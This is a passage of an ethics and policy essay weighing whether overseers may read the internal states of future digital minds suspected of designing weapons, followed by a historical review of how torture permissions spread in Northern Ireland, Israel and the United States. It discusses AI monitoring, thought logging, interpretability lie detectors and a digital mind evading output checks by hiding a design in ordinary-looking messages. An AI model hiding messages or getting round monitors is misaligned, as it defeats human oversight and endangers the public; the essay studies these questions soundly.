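Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu had made a related argument in *Unfit for the Future* (2012). It is much easier to harm people than to help them to the same degree, they argued, and technology makes this worse because a handful of terrorists with a biological weapon could kill millions. They therefore thought liberal democracies might have to accept more surveillance, and they doubted that a moral right to privacy ruled this out. Their best-known proposal, to improve people's moral motivation by biomedical means, is more drastic than reading a mind because it changes what a person wants.

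Neither work is about digital minds that design weapons. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) comes closer. It argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably drive a century of technological progress in under a decade, and that the results could include bioweapons, drone swarms and weapons nobody has yet thought of. It also lists the rights of digital beings among the questions people should start working on early.

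Progress at that speed would leave less time to try gentler measures, which strengthens the argument for reading minds, but it would also make mistakes more likely. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations over the Cuban missile crisis, believed that the American government would have chosen a much riskier course with only twenty-four hours to decide.

### How far Bostrom's conclusion goes

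Bostrom finds that weaker precautions, such as censoring dangerous research, restricting materials and deterring attackers, would each fail against some black balls. He thinks the general solution to weapons that individuals can make is "preventive policing", the ability to intercept anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction.

Bostrom illustrates this with what he calls the High-tech Panopticon. Everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software classifies what the wearer is doing and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can ask for an explanation or dispatch the police. He estimates that monitoring everyone on Earth would cost less than 1 per cent of world output if the price fell to about $140 per person per year.

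Bostrom does not recommend building it. He concludes that the hypothesis gives a *pro tanto* reason for stronger surveillance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. The strength of that reason depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true. He mentions the disadvantages only briefly, because he thinks people know them well. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on every part of life. People who thought everything they did was on record might also become bland and cautious.

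Bostrom stresses timing more. Warning of an attack could come only hours or days ahead, while a surveillance system would take years to build. A government could build one in advance and leave it switched off, but he admits that this "turnkey totalitarianism" is itself a risk. He suggests reducing it by requiring several independent parties to agree before anyone can use the system, and by showing officials only the information they need.

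The overseers of a future digital mind would face the same problem. They could not start reading minds on the day they became suspicious unless they had already developed a way to do it. Developing one would require practice, possibly on minds that nobody suspected.

Bostrom also predicts that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. He does not endorse this view. But anyone who accepted that ratio for prison would find it hard to object to the same ratio for mind reading, which would presumably do innocent people much less harm.

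The tags in Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon record what people do, say and type, so thoughts stay private until someone acts on them. That may be enough to catch human bomb-makers, who have to gather materials and use their hands. A digital mind could finish a design without doing anything a camera would pick up. But to get the weapon built, it would still have to send the design to someone or operate machinery, and overseers who controlled its connections could check what went out. So Bostrom's reasoning extends to reading minds only if watching their output would not be enough, for instance because a mind could hide a design in ordinary-looking messages.

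### What the overseers would need to know

Finding that a mind is thinking about a weapon would not show that it wants to make one. Much of interpretability, the practice of explaining what AI systems are doing in terms people can understand, looks for concepts. But as Chalmers (2025) explains in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even knowing the whole proposition would not reveal what the system wants, because believing that a war has started is very different from wanting one.

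Chalmers wants researchers to identify propositional attitudes, such as believing that something is true, or wanting or intending it to happen. A mind developing a vaccine and a mind developing a weapon may both think about the same virus, so the overseers would need to know what each was trying to achieve.

His central challenge for the field is "thought logging", or building systems that record all of an AI system's most relevant attitudes over time. He calls this a long-term project and says researchers can make at least partial progress on it. If it succeeded, it would be much easier to accept the premise that reading a mind would reveal a weapon.

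But a thought log goes well beyond what the argument for reading a suspected mind requires. It records everything from the start, so it resembles a permanent wiretap more than a search.

### Suspicion as a condition

Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims consider this difference in *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?* (2025). They ask whether common safety measures, including surveillance, would be objectionable if AI systems had moral status, as they would be if done to people. They find targeted monitoring on credible suspicion easier to accept than general monitoring. MINT Research's review *AI Welfare* treats the discovery of this tension between safety and welfare as the sharpest conceptual contribution of the recent literature.

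That is the most defensible form of the argument. It resembles ordinary search law and would protect most minds from being read.

But the condition works only if evidence can come from somewhere other than mind reading. A mind might ask for data on dangerous viruses that its task did not require, or another mind might report it. A careful weapon designer would avoid leaving such evidence, and overseers who waited for it would miss the designer. The worse the weapon, the less willing they would be to take that chance. Someone who accepts the argument for reading one suspected mind therefore needs a reason not to read them all, and can't assume that a clever and dangerous mind would always look suspicious. The reason could be that general monitoring is a much greater wrong, or that Bostrom's fears about despotism apply to it more strongly.

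### The claim that no public interest is enough

The case against begins with the law on human thought. As the UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, Shaheed (2021) concludes in his report *Freedom of thought* that states "legally cannot ever interfere with freedom of thought", even in a public emergency.

Shaheed is more tentative about what the right includes. He proposes four "possible attributes": freedom from having to reveal one's thoughts, freedom from punishment for them, freedom from impermissible alteration of them, and an environment in which people can think freely. But he notes that the UN Human Rights Committee's comment on compelled disclosure implies that mental privacy is a core part of the right. He adds that the American Convention on Human Rights protects "freedom of thought and expression" together, and that freedom of thought is apparently not absolute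 under that treaty.

An absolute ban on forced disclosure therefore depends on two claims, that freedom of thought is absolute and that it covers disclosure. The first claim has much better support. O'Callaghan and colleagues say the "dominant view" among scholars is that the right is absolute, but they find no consensus on what it protects. They also ask whether absolute protection for every unexpressed thought would be desirable.

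A policy paper also called *Freedom of Thought: Reviving and Protecting a Forgotten Human Right* ranks the right to freedom of thought with the bans on torture and slavery, and describes unlawful interference as "so morally repugnant that it can never be justified". It calls the right a peremptory norm, which goes further than the UN Human Rights Committee did. It also warns against letting philosophical questions about intelligent machines distract people from the freedom of humans, so it offers little support for extending the right to software.

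Shaheed's examples suggest a practical reason for refusing all exceptions. Many governments already monitor communications because they believe they can identify "extremist thinking" and intervene before anyone acts on it. The Chinese government reportedly uses biometric data and digital surveillance to find "unhealthy thought". These inferences may be wrong, and a state can still punish people for them. People who know that someone is watching also start to censor what they write and read, and some scholars think this eventually changes what they think. Officials could justify all of this by saying that every attack begins as a thought, and so does a weapon that a digital mind designs.

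An absolutist would instead wait for the suspect to act. This is reasonable with human suspects, since the police can intervene when someone buys the materials. Waiting is riskier with a digital mind if its first act is to publish a recipe that anyone can follow.

A middle position would let overseers read a thought but not punish it. The Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Nordic-Baltic Statement on freedom of religion and belief*, a response to Shaheed's report, says that states must never punish people for mere thoughts, including "unexecuted intentions". That doesn't settle whether a state may read those thoughts. If the overseers of a digital mind found a design, they could cut the mind's connections or warn the people who control the materials, and neither step would have to be a punishment. Erasing the design from the mind would be harder to defend, because the overseers would be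 altering the mind's thoughts as well as reading them.

It may also be unclear where a digital mind's thoughts end. Some philosophers argue that a diary or a phone can be part of a person's thinking if the person relies on it as they would on memory. O'Callaghan and colleagues take this idea seriously and mention a proposal to treat some data breaches as a kind of personal assault. Shaheed worries that giving such records absolute protection would cause difficulties for the justice system, and observes that the qualified right to privacy already covers them. If a future digital mind worked out its designs in written notes, overseers could reasonably argue that the notes had only this qualified protection. They could then read the notes first, and examine the mind's internal states only if the notes gave them grounds to.

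### Emma

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue from an invented case. In 2080 a company called OpenMind creates Emma, an emulated brain based on scans of thousands of volunteers. Emma is very probably conscious, and her mental abilities come to match or exceed those of a normal adult. Before selling her services, OpenMind tries to align her, that is, to make sure her goals fit human values. Bradley and Saad identify ten ways this process is liable to wrong her, including surveillance.

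OpenMind monitors Emma's thinking and behaviour constantly. It usually hides this from her to learn how she would think if nobody were watching, so she cannot consent. Bradley and Saad compare her to citizens of a future totalitarian state that monitors their thoughts as well as their activities. Her later approval would not settle the matter, because OpenMind would by then have deceived her and reshaped her values. They also doubt that her consent could ever be informed while the safety tests depend on deceiving her.

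The example is a strong objection to general monitoring. Emma has done nothing to attract suspicion, yet just one stage of her training lasts about ten million subjective years, in less than two years of outside time. It is less clear how much of the wrong lies in the reading itself, because OpenMind also alters her. When it finds a pattern of thought it dislikes, it changes her until the pattern disappears, sometimes by making her anxious or afraid whenever the thought occurs. If overseers read a suspected mind once, on good evidence, and left it alone after finding it innocent, they would do little else that OpenMind does to Emma.

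Some monitoring might even be for Emma's benefit. Bradley and Saad consider having OpenMind watch her internal states to keep her out of any that correspond to pain in humans. They doubt this would work reliably, because much of her training puts her in states that no human brain has ever been in. But a rule against all reading without consent would forbid the attempt, at least in the early stages, when Emma is too confused to consent.

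### Replies to the lesser-evil defence

OpenMind could defend mistreating Emma as the lesser evil. It might say that treating her ethically would give humanity less protection from unsafe emulations or let less scrupulous companies win the market, or that a delay would do civilisation too much harm. The argument for reading a suspected mind takes the same form, with a weapon as the greater evil.

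Bradley and Saad reply that people have often committed atrocities against outsiders for the good of their own group. They argue that we rightly set a very high bar for harming some individuals for the possible benefit of others, so our default response should be scepticism. This is a good reason to demand strong evidence before reading a mind, but it doesn't show that no evidence could be strong enough. They accept that aligning minds like Emma could in principle be justified.

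They think the appeal to competition is partly self-fulfilling. If every company mistreats its emulations because it expects its rivals to, the companies create the race they all cite as an excuse. The leading company has a special duty not to contribute to such a race. This reply is weak against someone who wants to read a mind to stop a weapon, unless the overseers could have paused the mind and kept it running only to stay ahead of a competitor.

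Bradley and Saad's most interesting point is that an AI's makers are responsible for the danger it poses. They use it to dispute the claim that OpenMind may destroy unaligned versions of Emma in self-defence. They compare destroying her to assassinating innocent scientists because their abilities could be misused. If Emma is more dangerous than a scientist, that is because OpenMind chose to create her while knowing the risk, so it can hardly plead self-defence. The same objection seems to apply to reading her mind. The legal defence of necessity also usually fails if the defendant created the danger.

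The comparison with scientists also supports the argument for reading minds. Nobody may kill a biologist for knowing how to make a virus more deadly, but Bostrom suggests monitoring scientists in laboratories as a modest first step, and few people would call that an atrocity. But laboratory monitoring covers only conduct, and scientists can avoid it by choosing another job.

People who create a danger still have a duty to deal with it. If a zoo carelessly lets a tiger escape, its keepers have more reason than anyone to catch it. The people a weapon would kill did not create the digital mind, and a government could act on their behalf even if the company that made the mind had lost any right to complain. The makers' responsibility does mean that they would owe the mind something, particularly if they read it and found nothing. Bradley and Saad deny that the makers could fully make up for this.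 They quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's remark that supporting a colleague's pay rise does not entitle you to punch her in the nose.

The point about responsibility is strongest before the mind exists. Bradley and Saad want developers to delay creating minds like Emma until someone has solved the ethical problems of aligning them. A company that ignored this advice and later faced an emergency could truthfully say that nothing less intrusive would work in time, although it had earlier rejected a less intrusive measure, which was to delay creating the mind.

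### Law and practice in 2026

No law appears to recognise freedom of thought for a digital mind. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) knew of no government or international governmental organisation with a plan for the possible arrival of such minds. MINT Research finds digital minds almost entirely absent from the major governance frameworks, and reports that some American states have already moved to ban legal personhood for AI. Such a ban would make it harder for a digital mind to claim any right in court, including privacy.

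*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) says that digital minds "remain, for now, largely hypothetical". It allows that current AI systems may have moral status, but only if most mainstream theories are wrong or the systems satisfy them in some unobvious way. Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 experts in early 2025, who gave a median probability of 20 per cent that computer systems with subjective experience would exist by 2030, and 50 per cent by 2050. These figures may be too high, because people who take digital minds seriously were more likely to be in the sample. The experts disagreed about whether AI safety efforts would conflict with the welfare of digital minds. Some named monitoring as a possible harm, while others hoped that the same interpretability tools would serve both safety and welfare.

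People who work on AI are also divided over whether AI models will ever need protections like human rights. In a survey reported in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), 42 per cent of practitioners strongly rejected the idea, 17 per cent rejected it less firmly and 21 per cent were neutral, so at most about a fifth agreed.

Developers routinely inspect the AI systems they build, without needing any specific suspicion. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that if models become able to report on their own internal states, interpretability researchers may turn to building "lie detectors" that check those reports. It advises against drawing strong conclusions about consciousness from its results, but adds that people may have to decide whether AI systems deserve moral consideration before philosophers have settled the underlying questions. If a later system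 turned out to have moral status, its developers would probably have been reading its mind since its training began.

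## Whether limited permission to coerce stayed limited

Shue and Luban predicted that a permission to torture in emergencies would grow once a state had the staff and guidelines to use it. Britain, Israel and the United States have each let interrogators use painful methods on a restricted group of prisoners, and their records allow a rough test of that prediction. A permission can reach more prisoners, allow harsher methods or weaker grounds for using them, or spread to other agencies and countries, and it can grow in one of these ways without growing in the others.

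### Northern Ireland, 1971

On 9 August 1971 the authorities in Northern Ireland began to intern suspected members of the Irish Republican Army (IRA) without trial. They picked out twelve of the men they arrested that day, and two more in October, for "interrogation in depth". In *Ireland v. the United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights (1978) described the five techniques that the police used together on these men:

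- They made the prisoners stand for hours spreadeagled against a wall, on their toes, with most of their weight on their fingers.
- They put a dark bag over each man's head and at first removed it only for questioning.
- Between interrogations they kept the men in a room with a continuous loud hissing noise.
- They stopped the men from sleeping before interrogations.
- They gave them less food and drink.

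The British government conceded that someone at a "high level" had authorised the techniques, but nobody had put the permission in writing. The English Intelligence Centre had taught them orally to the Northern Irish police at a seminar in April 1971. There were few visible safeguards beyond a medical examination on arrival. The European Commission of Human Rights, which then investigated complaints before they reached the court, looked closely at two of the men, who had spent 23 and 29 hours at the wall over four or five days. The techniques left no physical injuries but caused acute psychiatric symptoms, and members of the security forces had also assaulted one of the two.

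Police holding centres dealt with about 3,276 people between August 1971 and June 1972. The fourteen men were 0.4 per cent of them, so by that measure the permission stayed limited. It was also short-lived. A committee under Sir Edmund Compton was already investigating the August interrogations when the police used the techniques on the last two men in October.

Other prisoners were beaten without any such authorisation. Some 2,000 people passed through Palace Barracks, an army camp near Belfast, and the court found that police there had beaten quite a large number of them in the autumn of 1971. The Commission said the beating of four men "was applied in a sort of scheme in order to make them speak". It concluded that the commanding officers must have known and had done nothing. Officers who knew their superiors had approved harsh methods for a few prisoners may have felt free to hit the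 rest. But mass arrests during a violent crisis might have led to beatings anyway, and the judgment does not show which explanation is right.

Compton's committee reported in November 1971 that the techniques were ill-treatment but not brutality. After an outcry, the government asked three senior figures, led by Lord Parker, to review the techniques. Two of them thought the techniques morally acceptable with safeguards against excessive use. The third, Lord Gardiner, disagreed. All three thought that at least some of the techniques were illegal under English law. On 2 March 1972, the day their report came out, the prime minister, Edward Heath, sided with Gardiner and banned all five techniques. The fourteen men later received between £10,000 and £25,000 each in compensation.

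The Irish government had already taken Britain to Strasbourg. In 1976 the Commission unanimously called the techniques torture, and Britain did not contest this. But in 1978 the court held that they were inhuman and degrading treatment that did not cause suffering of the "particular intensity and cruelty" implied by the word torture. Britain had broken Article 3 either way, but lawyers outside Europe could now cite a respected court for the view that a list of harsh methods fell short of torture. EachOther's *The Five Techniques* points out that American government lawyers did so after 2001, and that British soldiers used the techniques again in Iraq in 2003, leading to the death of a prisoner, Baha Mousa.

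In December 2014 Ireland asked the European Court of Human Rights to change its finding to torture. It cited documents that the Irish broadcaster RTÉ had uncovered, and argued that Britain had known more about the lasting harm than it had admitted. It also challenged a psychiatrist whom Britain had called as an expert. According to *Case of Ireland v. the United Kingdom* (2018), he had testified in 1975 that the techniques would do no lasting damage, while two other professors expected long-term effects. Britain had also instructed its own witnesses not to answer questions about the techniques.

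The court refused the request by six votes to one because the alleged new fact would not have decisively influenced the original findings, according to its information note, *Ireland v. the United Kingdom (revision)* (2018). Judge Síofra O'Leary dissented because she thought both of Ireland's grounds provided new facts, Irish Legal News' *ECtHR* reports. That September, a panel of five judges declined to send the case to the Grand Chamber (legal blog obiterj, 2018).

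The refusal left open whether the court would now call the techniques torture, as Amnesty International (2018) stressed. The court's standard had changed long before, in *Selmouni v. France* (1999). France cited the Irish case to argue that beating a man in custody was not torture. The judges replied that treatment they had once called inhuman might count as torture in future, according to *New Court, New Thresholds, New Obligations*, a study of the court's case law. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court said that the treatment of the fourteen men would probably count as torture by modern standards.

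### Israel from 1987

Israel's permission lasted much longer. In 1987 a commission led by Moshe Landau, a former president of the Supreme Court, reported that interrogators from the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, had used physical pressure on Palestinian suspects for about sixteen years and had routinely lied about it in court. The commission condemned the lying but accepted much of the pressure. It recommended that interrogators rely mainly on psychological methods and use "a moderate measure of physical pressure" if those failed.

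The commission thought it had set firm limits. The pressure must never amount to torture and had to be proportionate to the danger. Senior officers were to supervise it under written rules, kept in a secret annex, that ministers would review. Landau based the permission legally on the necessity defence, which he turned into advance guidance for a whole service. He also saw no great difference between a bomb due to explode in five minutes and one due to explode in five days.

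By the 1990s the service was using these methods on a large scale. The Israeli human rights organisation B'Tselem estimated in 1998 that the Shin Bet interrogated 1,000 to 1,500 Palestinians a year and tortured about 85 per cent of them. Interrogators tied prisoners to low, tilted chairs with sacks over their heads and loud music playing, or shook them so violently that their heads snapped back and forth. One prisoner, Abd al-Samad Harizat, died after being shaken in 1995. The prime minister, Yitzhak Rabin, then said that interrogators had shaken 8,000 people. The UN Committee against Torture considered several of the methods torture, as Human Rights Watch's *United Nations Committee Against Torture* (1998) noted.

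B'Tselem's figure is an estimate by a critic of the government, but even half that number would be hard to reconcile with a measure for exceptional cases. The figure does not prove that the Landau rules caused the growth, because the Shin Bet had used force for years before them and nobody has a reliable count for that period. But the rules certainly gave an existing practice official approval and let the Shin Bet decide when a case was serious enough to use force.

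In September 1999 Israel's High Court of Justice ended that arrangement. Nine judges held that the Shin Bet had no legal authority to shake prisoners, tie them in the painful seated position, make them crouch on their toes or deprive them of sleep to break them. The necessity defence could not supply that authority, because it excuses an individual after the event and does not empower an agency in advance. Interrogators on trial could still plead it. The court said a danger could be imminent enough even if a bomb would not explode for a few weeks, provided the explosion was certain and there was no other way to stop it.

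Interrogations seem to have become less violent after the ruling. The UN's Geneva press service reports in *Experts of the Committee against Torture Commend Israel's Initiative* (2025) that people filed more than 1,450 torture complaints against the Shin Bet between 2001 and 2022, or roughly 66 a year. Many victims never complain, and some complaints are false. Still, the large gap between 66 complaints and B'Tselem's 850 victims fits with a real decline. If so, a court reversed the growth of a permission that had lasted twelve years.

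The necessity exception survived. Israel's *Sixth periodic report submitted by Israel under article 19 of the Convention* (2021) maintains that necessity comes up in only "a minute percentage" of Shin Bet interrogations of terrorism suspects. Outsiders cannot check this because the agency's rules and methods are secret by law, and an Israeli court has refused a request to disclose them. The 1,450 complaints led to three criminal investigations and no indictments.

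Two later rulings made the exception easier to use. The Shin Bet interrogated As'ad Abu Ghosh in 2007 as a suspected Hamas member. He later asked the High Court to order a criminal investigation, and the court refused in December 2017. It accepted that interrogators had used "special methods", but not that these amounted to torture, and it found that the necessity defence covered them. It also left in place internal rules under which interrogators consult senior officers before using such methods. This restored something close to advance permission, although the judges denied that the rules gave any.

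Fares Tbeish brought a similar case and lost in November 2018. The Shin Bet believed that he knew about hidden weapons and planned attacks. The court accepted that necessity could apply without a known attack at a particular time, because the need to act, rather than the attack, had to be immediate. The test had moved from a bomb due in five days (Landau) to one due in a few weeks, and then to weapons that someone might use at some point. Under the Tbeish test, an official could treat almost any member of an armed group as a ticking bomb.

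The *Sixth periodic report* does not give the number of these interrogations, so it is unclear how often the wider test mattered. In one case that became public, Israel suspected Samer Arbeed of leading a cell that had killed a teenager in August 2019. The Shin Bet interrogated him, with special permission according to Israeli media, and doctors then treated him for broken ribs and kidney failure. The attorney general closed the investigation into the interrogation in 2021 without charges.

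### Israel since October 2023

On 7 October 2023 Hamas and other groups killed more than 1,200 people in Israel and took about 250 hostages, many of whom they abused and tortured. Allegations about Israel's detention centres multiplied during the war that followed. They include severe beatings, electric shocks, waterboarding (pouring water over a cloth on the prisoner's face to simulate drowning), starvation and sexual violence. In *Torture as State Policy* (2025), the Public Committee Against Torture in Israel, an Israeli organisation, accuses the state of deliberately using torture and dismantling what safeguards existed.

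In November 2025, the UN Committee against Torture reviewed Israel for the first time since 2016. One of its experts, Peter Vedel Kessing, told the Israeli delegation of reports that 80 prisoners had died in detention, at least twelve with signs of torture, and that nobody had been held accountable. According to UN Geneva, he also asked whether Shin Bet interrogators were immune from prosecution if their treatment of a prisoner fell short of torture and there was a real threat to life. Another expert said that necessity could never be a defence to torture and asked Israel to reconsider.

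Israel's ambassador, Daniel Meron, rejected the claim of systematic abuse. He described any mistreatment as exceptional and accused some committee members of relying on disinformation. The delegation made several more specific replies:

- Cameras transmit every Shin Bet interrogation to a separate control room, and interrogators do not know when anyone is watching.
- Inspectors examine every interrogation that used special measures out of necessity, even if the prisoner does not complain.
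- The army has opened 13 criminal investigations into alleged mistreatment of detainees, and a military court has convicted one soldier.
- Prison inspectors have received 397 claims of ill-treatment of security detainees since the attack and have passed 158 cases to state prosecutors.

Live monitoring is a serious safeguard, and Meron's colleagues said they knew of no other security agency that had it. But it covers Shin Bet interrogation rooms, while many of the worst allegations concern army camps and prisons.

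The committee announced its conclusions on 28 November. According to UN Geneva's *Committee against Torture Adopts Concluding Observations on Albania, Argentina, Bahrain and Israel* (2025), it condemned the Hamas attack and expressed concern about reports of "a de facto State policy of organised and widespread torture". The committee took these reports very seriously but had not tested them as a court would. It recommended that Israel consider an independent commission to investigate all allegations from the war. *Summary of Concluding Observations*, by Adalah, a legal centre for Palestinian citizens of Israel, quotes some stronger passages. The committee said the number of deaths in custody appeared "abnormally high", and that the seven-month sentence in the only conviction it knew of did not reflect the severity of the offence. It also recommended a law banning torture without exception.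 Middle East Eye reported that the committee objected to the necessity exemption itself.

These allegations are much graver than anything the High Court considered in 2017 and 2018, but most of them are poor evidence about the necessity exception. A guard who beats a prisoner in a cell does not claim to be searching for a bomb, and the committee described the prison conditions as apparent collective punishment. The war and the anger after the attack are more obvious causes. The exception may still have contributed, because investigators had closed nearly every complaint against the Shin Bet for two decades, and guards and soldiers could have concluded that their own abuses would also go unpunished.

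### The United States after 2001

The American programme initially set a lower bar for detaining people than for coercing them. Six days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) to detain people who posed a continuing, serious threat of violence or were planning terrorism. The authorisation did not mention interrogation. By November the agency's lawyers were discussing whether officers who tortured could plead necessity, and they cited Israel as an example.

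In March 2002 American and Pakistani forces captured Abu Zubaydah, whom the CIA took for one of al-Qaeda's leaders. On 1 August the Justice Department completed the memorandum that restricted the word torture to pain like that of organ failure. A second memorandum completed that day, which concerned only Abu Zubaydah, approved ten interrogation methods, including slapping him, slamming him against a flexible wall, shutting him in a small box, keeping him awake and waterboarding him.

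The second memorandum relied on conditions that resemble the ticking-bomb case. The CIA had told the lawyers it was certain that Abu Zubaydah was withholding information about planned attacks. A medical expert would be present throughout, and the agency did not expect to repeat the methods often, because they would soon lose their effect. The lawyers warned that their advice might not hold if the facts were different.

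The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence spent several years studying the CIA's records and published a summary in December 2014. According to the summary, interrogators waterboarded Abu Zubaydah at least 83 times that August. On the sixth day they told headquarters he was unlikely to have new information about current threats, but headquarters had them continue. The memorandum thus failed to restrain the agency even in the one case for which the lawyers had written it, although they had expected little repetition and their advice depended on certainty about what he knew.

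The programme then spread to other prisoners. The Senate committee found that the CIA held 119 people and used its "enhanced" techniques on at least 39 of them. At least 17 of the 39 underwent techniques that headquarters had not approved. The CIA waterboarded two other men, including Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the 11 September attacks and was waterboarded 183 times. It kept prisoners awake for up to 180 hours. One officer threatened a blindfolded prisoner with a pistol and a power drill. In November 2002 a prisoner named Gul Rahman died, probably of cold, after guards left him half-naked and chained to a concrete floor.

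At least 26 of the 119 did not meet the president's own standard for detention. They included a man with an intellectual disability, whom the CIA held only to put pressure on a relative, and two former CIA informants. Two others were there solely because a prisoner had made up stories about them under the enhanced techniques. This is a kind of growth that the ticking-bomb story leaves out, in which coercion produces false leads that supply the next prisoners. (The figure counts people wrongly detained, and the CIA did not use the techniques on all of them.)

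Parts of the government tried to restrain the programme. In 2004 the Justice Department withdrew the memorandum with the organ-failure definition, but in 2005 it approved most of the same techniques under a different definition. Meanwhile, similar methods had spread to the armed forces. In December 2002 the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, approved stress positions, hooding and dogs for use at Guantánamo Bay. The Senate Armed Services Committee concluded in 2008 that his decision had directly caused abuse there and contributed to abuse in Afghanistan and Iraq.

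Bush acknowledged the programme in September 2006. The CIA last used the techniques in November 2007, and President Barack Obama banned them in January 2009 by restricting all interrogators to the methods in the army's field manual. Congress made that limit law in 2015. A federal prosecutor who had examined the CIA's treatment of 101 detainees closed the inquiry in 2012 without charging anyone.

The Senate committee also examined the twenty successes the CIA had cited most often, and found the agency's account of each one wrong in some fundamental respect. In some cases the agency already had the information from another source, and in others the prisoner had given it before any coercion. Seven of the 39 prisoners had produced no intelligence.

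In a response written in 2013 and released alongside the summary, the CIA admitted that it had been unprepared to run a detention programme, had made serious mistakes in the early years and had held too few people to account. But it denied that it had systematically misled the White House, Congress or the public, and maintained that prisoners who had undergone the techniques gave information that helped to stop attacks and capture terrorists. Republican members of the Senate committee made similar points in their own dissent and complained that the staff had interviewed none of the officers involved. The complaint is fair, since officers might have explained decisions that look senseless in a cable, but it casts less doubt on the figures on detainees, which come from the agency's own records.

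The CIA took no position on whether it could have obtained the same information without the techniques, and called the answer unknowable. This concession matters because the ticking-bomb argument requires that nothing else would have worked.

### How many cases met the ticking-bomb conditions

On the published evidence, none of the interrogations in these three programmes clearly met all four conditions of the ticking-bomb case: a real bomb, a captive who knows where it is, an answer in time to stop it, and no other way to do so.

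The Northern Irish cases are the easiest to judge. The police waited two days before taking the first men to the interrogation centre, then kept them there for about a week. They would hardly have done this if they had been looking for a bomb about to explode. The European Court of Human Rights noted that the interrogations identified 700 IRA members and explained about 85 past incidents. This intelligence was valuable, and some of it may have saved lives later, but to justify the interrogations with it is to defend torture as a way to map an organisation, which would justify torturing almost any member at any time.

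Israel claims that it faced real ticking bombs, and it may have. Mayerfeld describes a test by the Public Committee Against Torture in Israel, which followed eight Palestinian prisoners who had complained of torture. In five cases the government gave the same standard reply, claiming to have reliable information about attacks liable to happen very soon. Prosecutors later charged four of those five men, but none with planning an attack due after the arrest. If the interrogators had prevented an imminent bombing, we would expect at least one such charge. But a campaigning organisation chose the eight cases, and prosecutors sometimes drop a charge to protect a secret source. The test shows that officials used the claim loosely, but not that it was always false.

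Abu Zubaydah was the closest match on paper in the American case. Mayerfeld recalls that John Kiriakou, a former CIA officer, told ABC News in 2007 that waterboarding him had stopped "maybe dozens of attacks". Kiriakou also said that Abu Zubaydah had broken in well under a minute. But Kiriakou had not been present, and documents that came out later showed 83 applications. The interrogators themselves believed that Abu Zubaydah had no new information about current threats, so he did not meet the second condition while the waterboarding was still going on.

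Some interrogations had aims other than preventing an attack. Ibn al-Shaykh al-Libi, a prisoner the CIA had sent to Egypt, said under torture that Iraq had trained al-Qaeda to use weapons of mass destruction. American officials used the claim to argue for the invasion of Iraq, and he later withdrew it. His case fits Scheppele's warning about interrogators who torture to learn whether a threat exists.

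Secrecy could hide a better case from a single operation, but probably not from whole programmes, because their officials were under investigation and had every reason to disclose a clear success. The CIA offered its twenty best examples, and even its own defence of them did not claim that the techniques had been the only way to get the information.

### What the three programmes cannot prove

All three programmes became famous because something went wrong. Suppose governments had secretly made thirty exceptions since 1950, and twenty-seven of them had covered one or two prisoners and then lapsed. Nobody would have set up an inquiry into those, and the other three would make it seem that every exception grows. In 1988, German police beat a kidnapper and found the child alive. The case is little discussed outside the legal literature, and no torture service seems to have developed from it.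 Secrecy can also hide exceptions that grew much larger than these three, so the missing cases need not all be ones that stayed limited.

We also cannot tell from these programmes what would have happened without permission. Police in Northern Ireland beat prisoners whom no order had singled out, and the Shin Bet used force for sixteen years before Landau approved it. All three states were fighting armed groups that killed civilians, and fear and anger alone can make interrogators more violent. Mayerfeld reports Rejali's calculation that in Algiers in 1957 the French tortured at least fifteen innocent people for every member of the independence movement. But the army had never worked under a narrow exception, so the case is not evidence of whether such exceptions expand.

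The smallest programme was also the shortest. Heath banned the five techniques only about seven months after their first use, and prisoners' complaints became public within days. We cannot know whether fourteen prisoners would have become hundreds over twelve years, as plausibly happened in Israel. The Israeli record after 1999 is better evidence that growth is not inevitable, because a court cut back the permission and the practice apparently shrank.

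The strongest evidence that the limits loosened concerns the grounds for coercion. In Israel, the courts accepted less and less immediate dangers. In the United States, a permission that depended on certainty about what one man knew became a programme for at least 39 people, some of whom knew nothing useful. In both countries, the officials who wanted the information also decided, at least at first, whether the case was urgent enough. The torture warrants that Dershowitz proposed would have given that decision to a judge. None of the three governments tried them, so their records do not directly refute his proposal. However, Israel's judges did review cases afterwards, and relaxed the test themselves.

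Permission to read future digital minds could widen in the same way if overseers first required strong evidence of a weapon and later accepted vague suspicion.

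## Whether absolute bans hold when governments feel threatened

In Britain, Israel and the United States, the officials who coerced prisoners had some kind of permission to do it. Other governments have faced a threat while the ban still applied to them in full, and have looked for a way around it. An absolute ban can fail in three ways:

- Amendment: lawmakers openly write an exception into the ban, or the state leaves the treaty.
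- Redefinition: the wording stays the same, but officials or judges decide that fewer acts fall under it, or make a breach harder to prove.
- Secret breach: officials do what the ban forbids and hide it.

Amending an absolute ban is the rarest way to weaken it. Nobody has added an exception to the torture ban in Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights since states signed it in 1950. Greece's military government left the Convention in December 1969, after European investigators found that its police tortured prisoners, but Greece rejoined in 1974 once the regime had fallen. The nearest thing to an open exception in a democracy may be *Suresh*, a 2002 case in which Canada's Supreme Court declined to rule out deporting someone to face torture in exceptional circumstances.

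The American memorandum of August 2002 redefined torture, while the Shin Bet breached the ban secretly and hid this with false testimony before 1987. Redefining a ban leaves a record in a government's legal papers, but a secret breach may leave none, so court cases are much better evidence about redefinition than about secret breaches.

### Deporting people to countries that torture

The Strasbourg court has long held that a state breaches Article 3 if it sends someone to a country where they face a real risk of ill-treatment. The ban has come under more pressure over this rule than over interrogation. A government that wants to deport a suspected terrorist does not have to defend torturing anyone itself.

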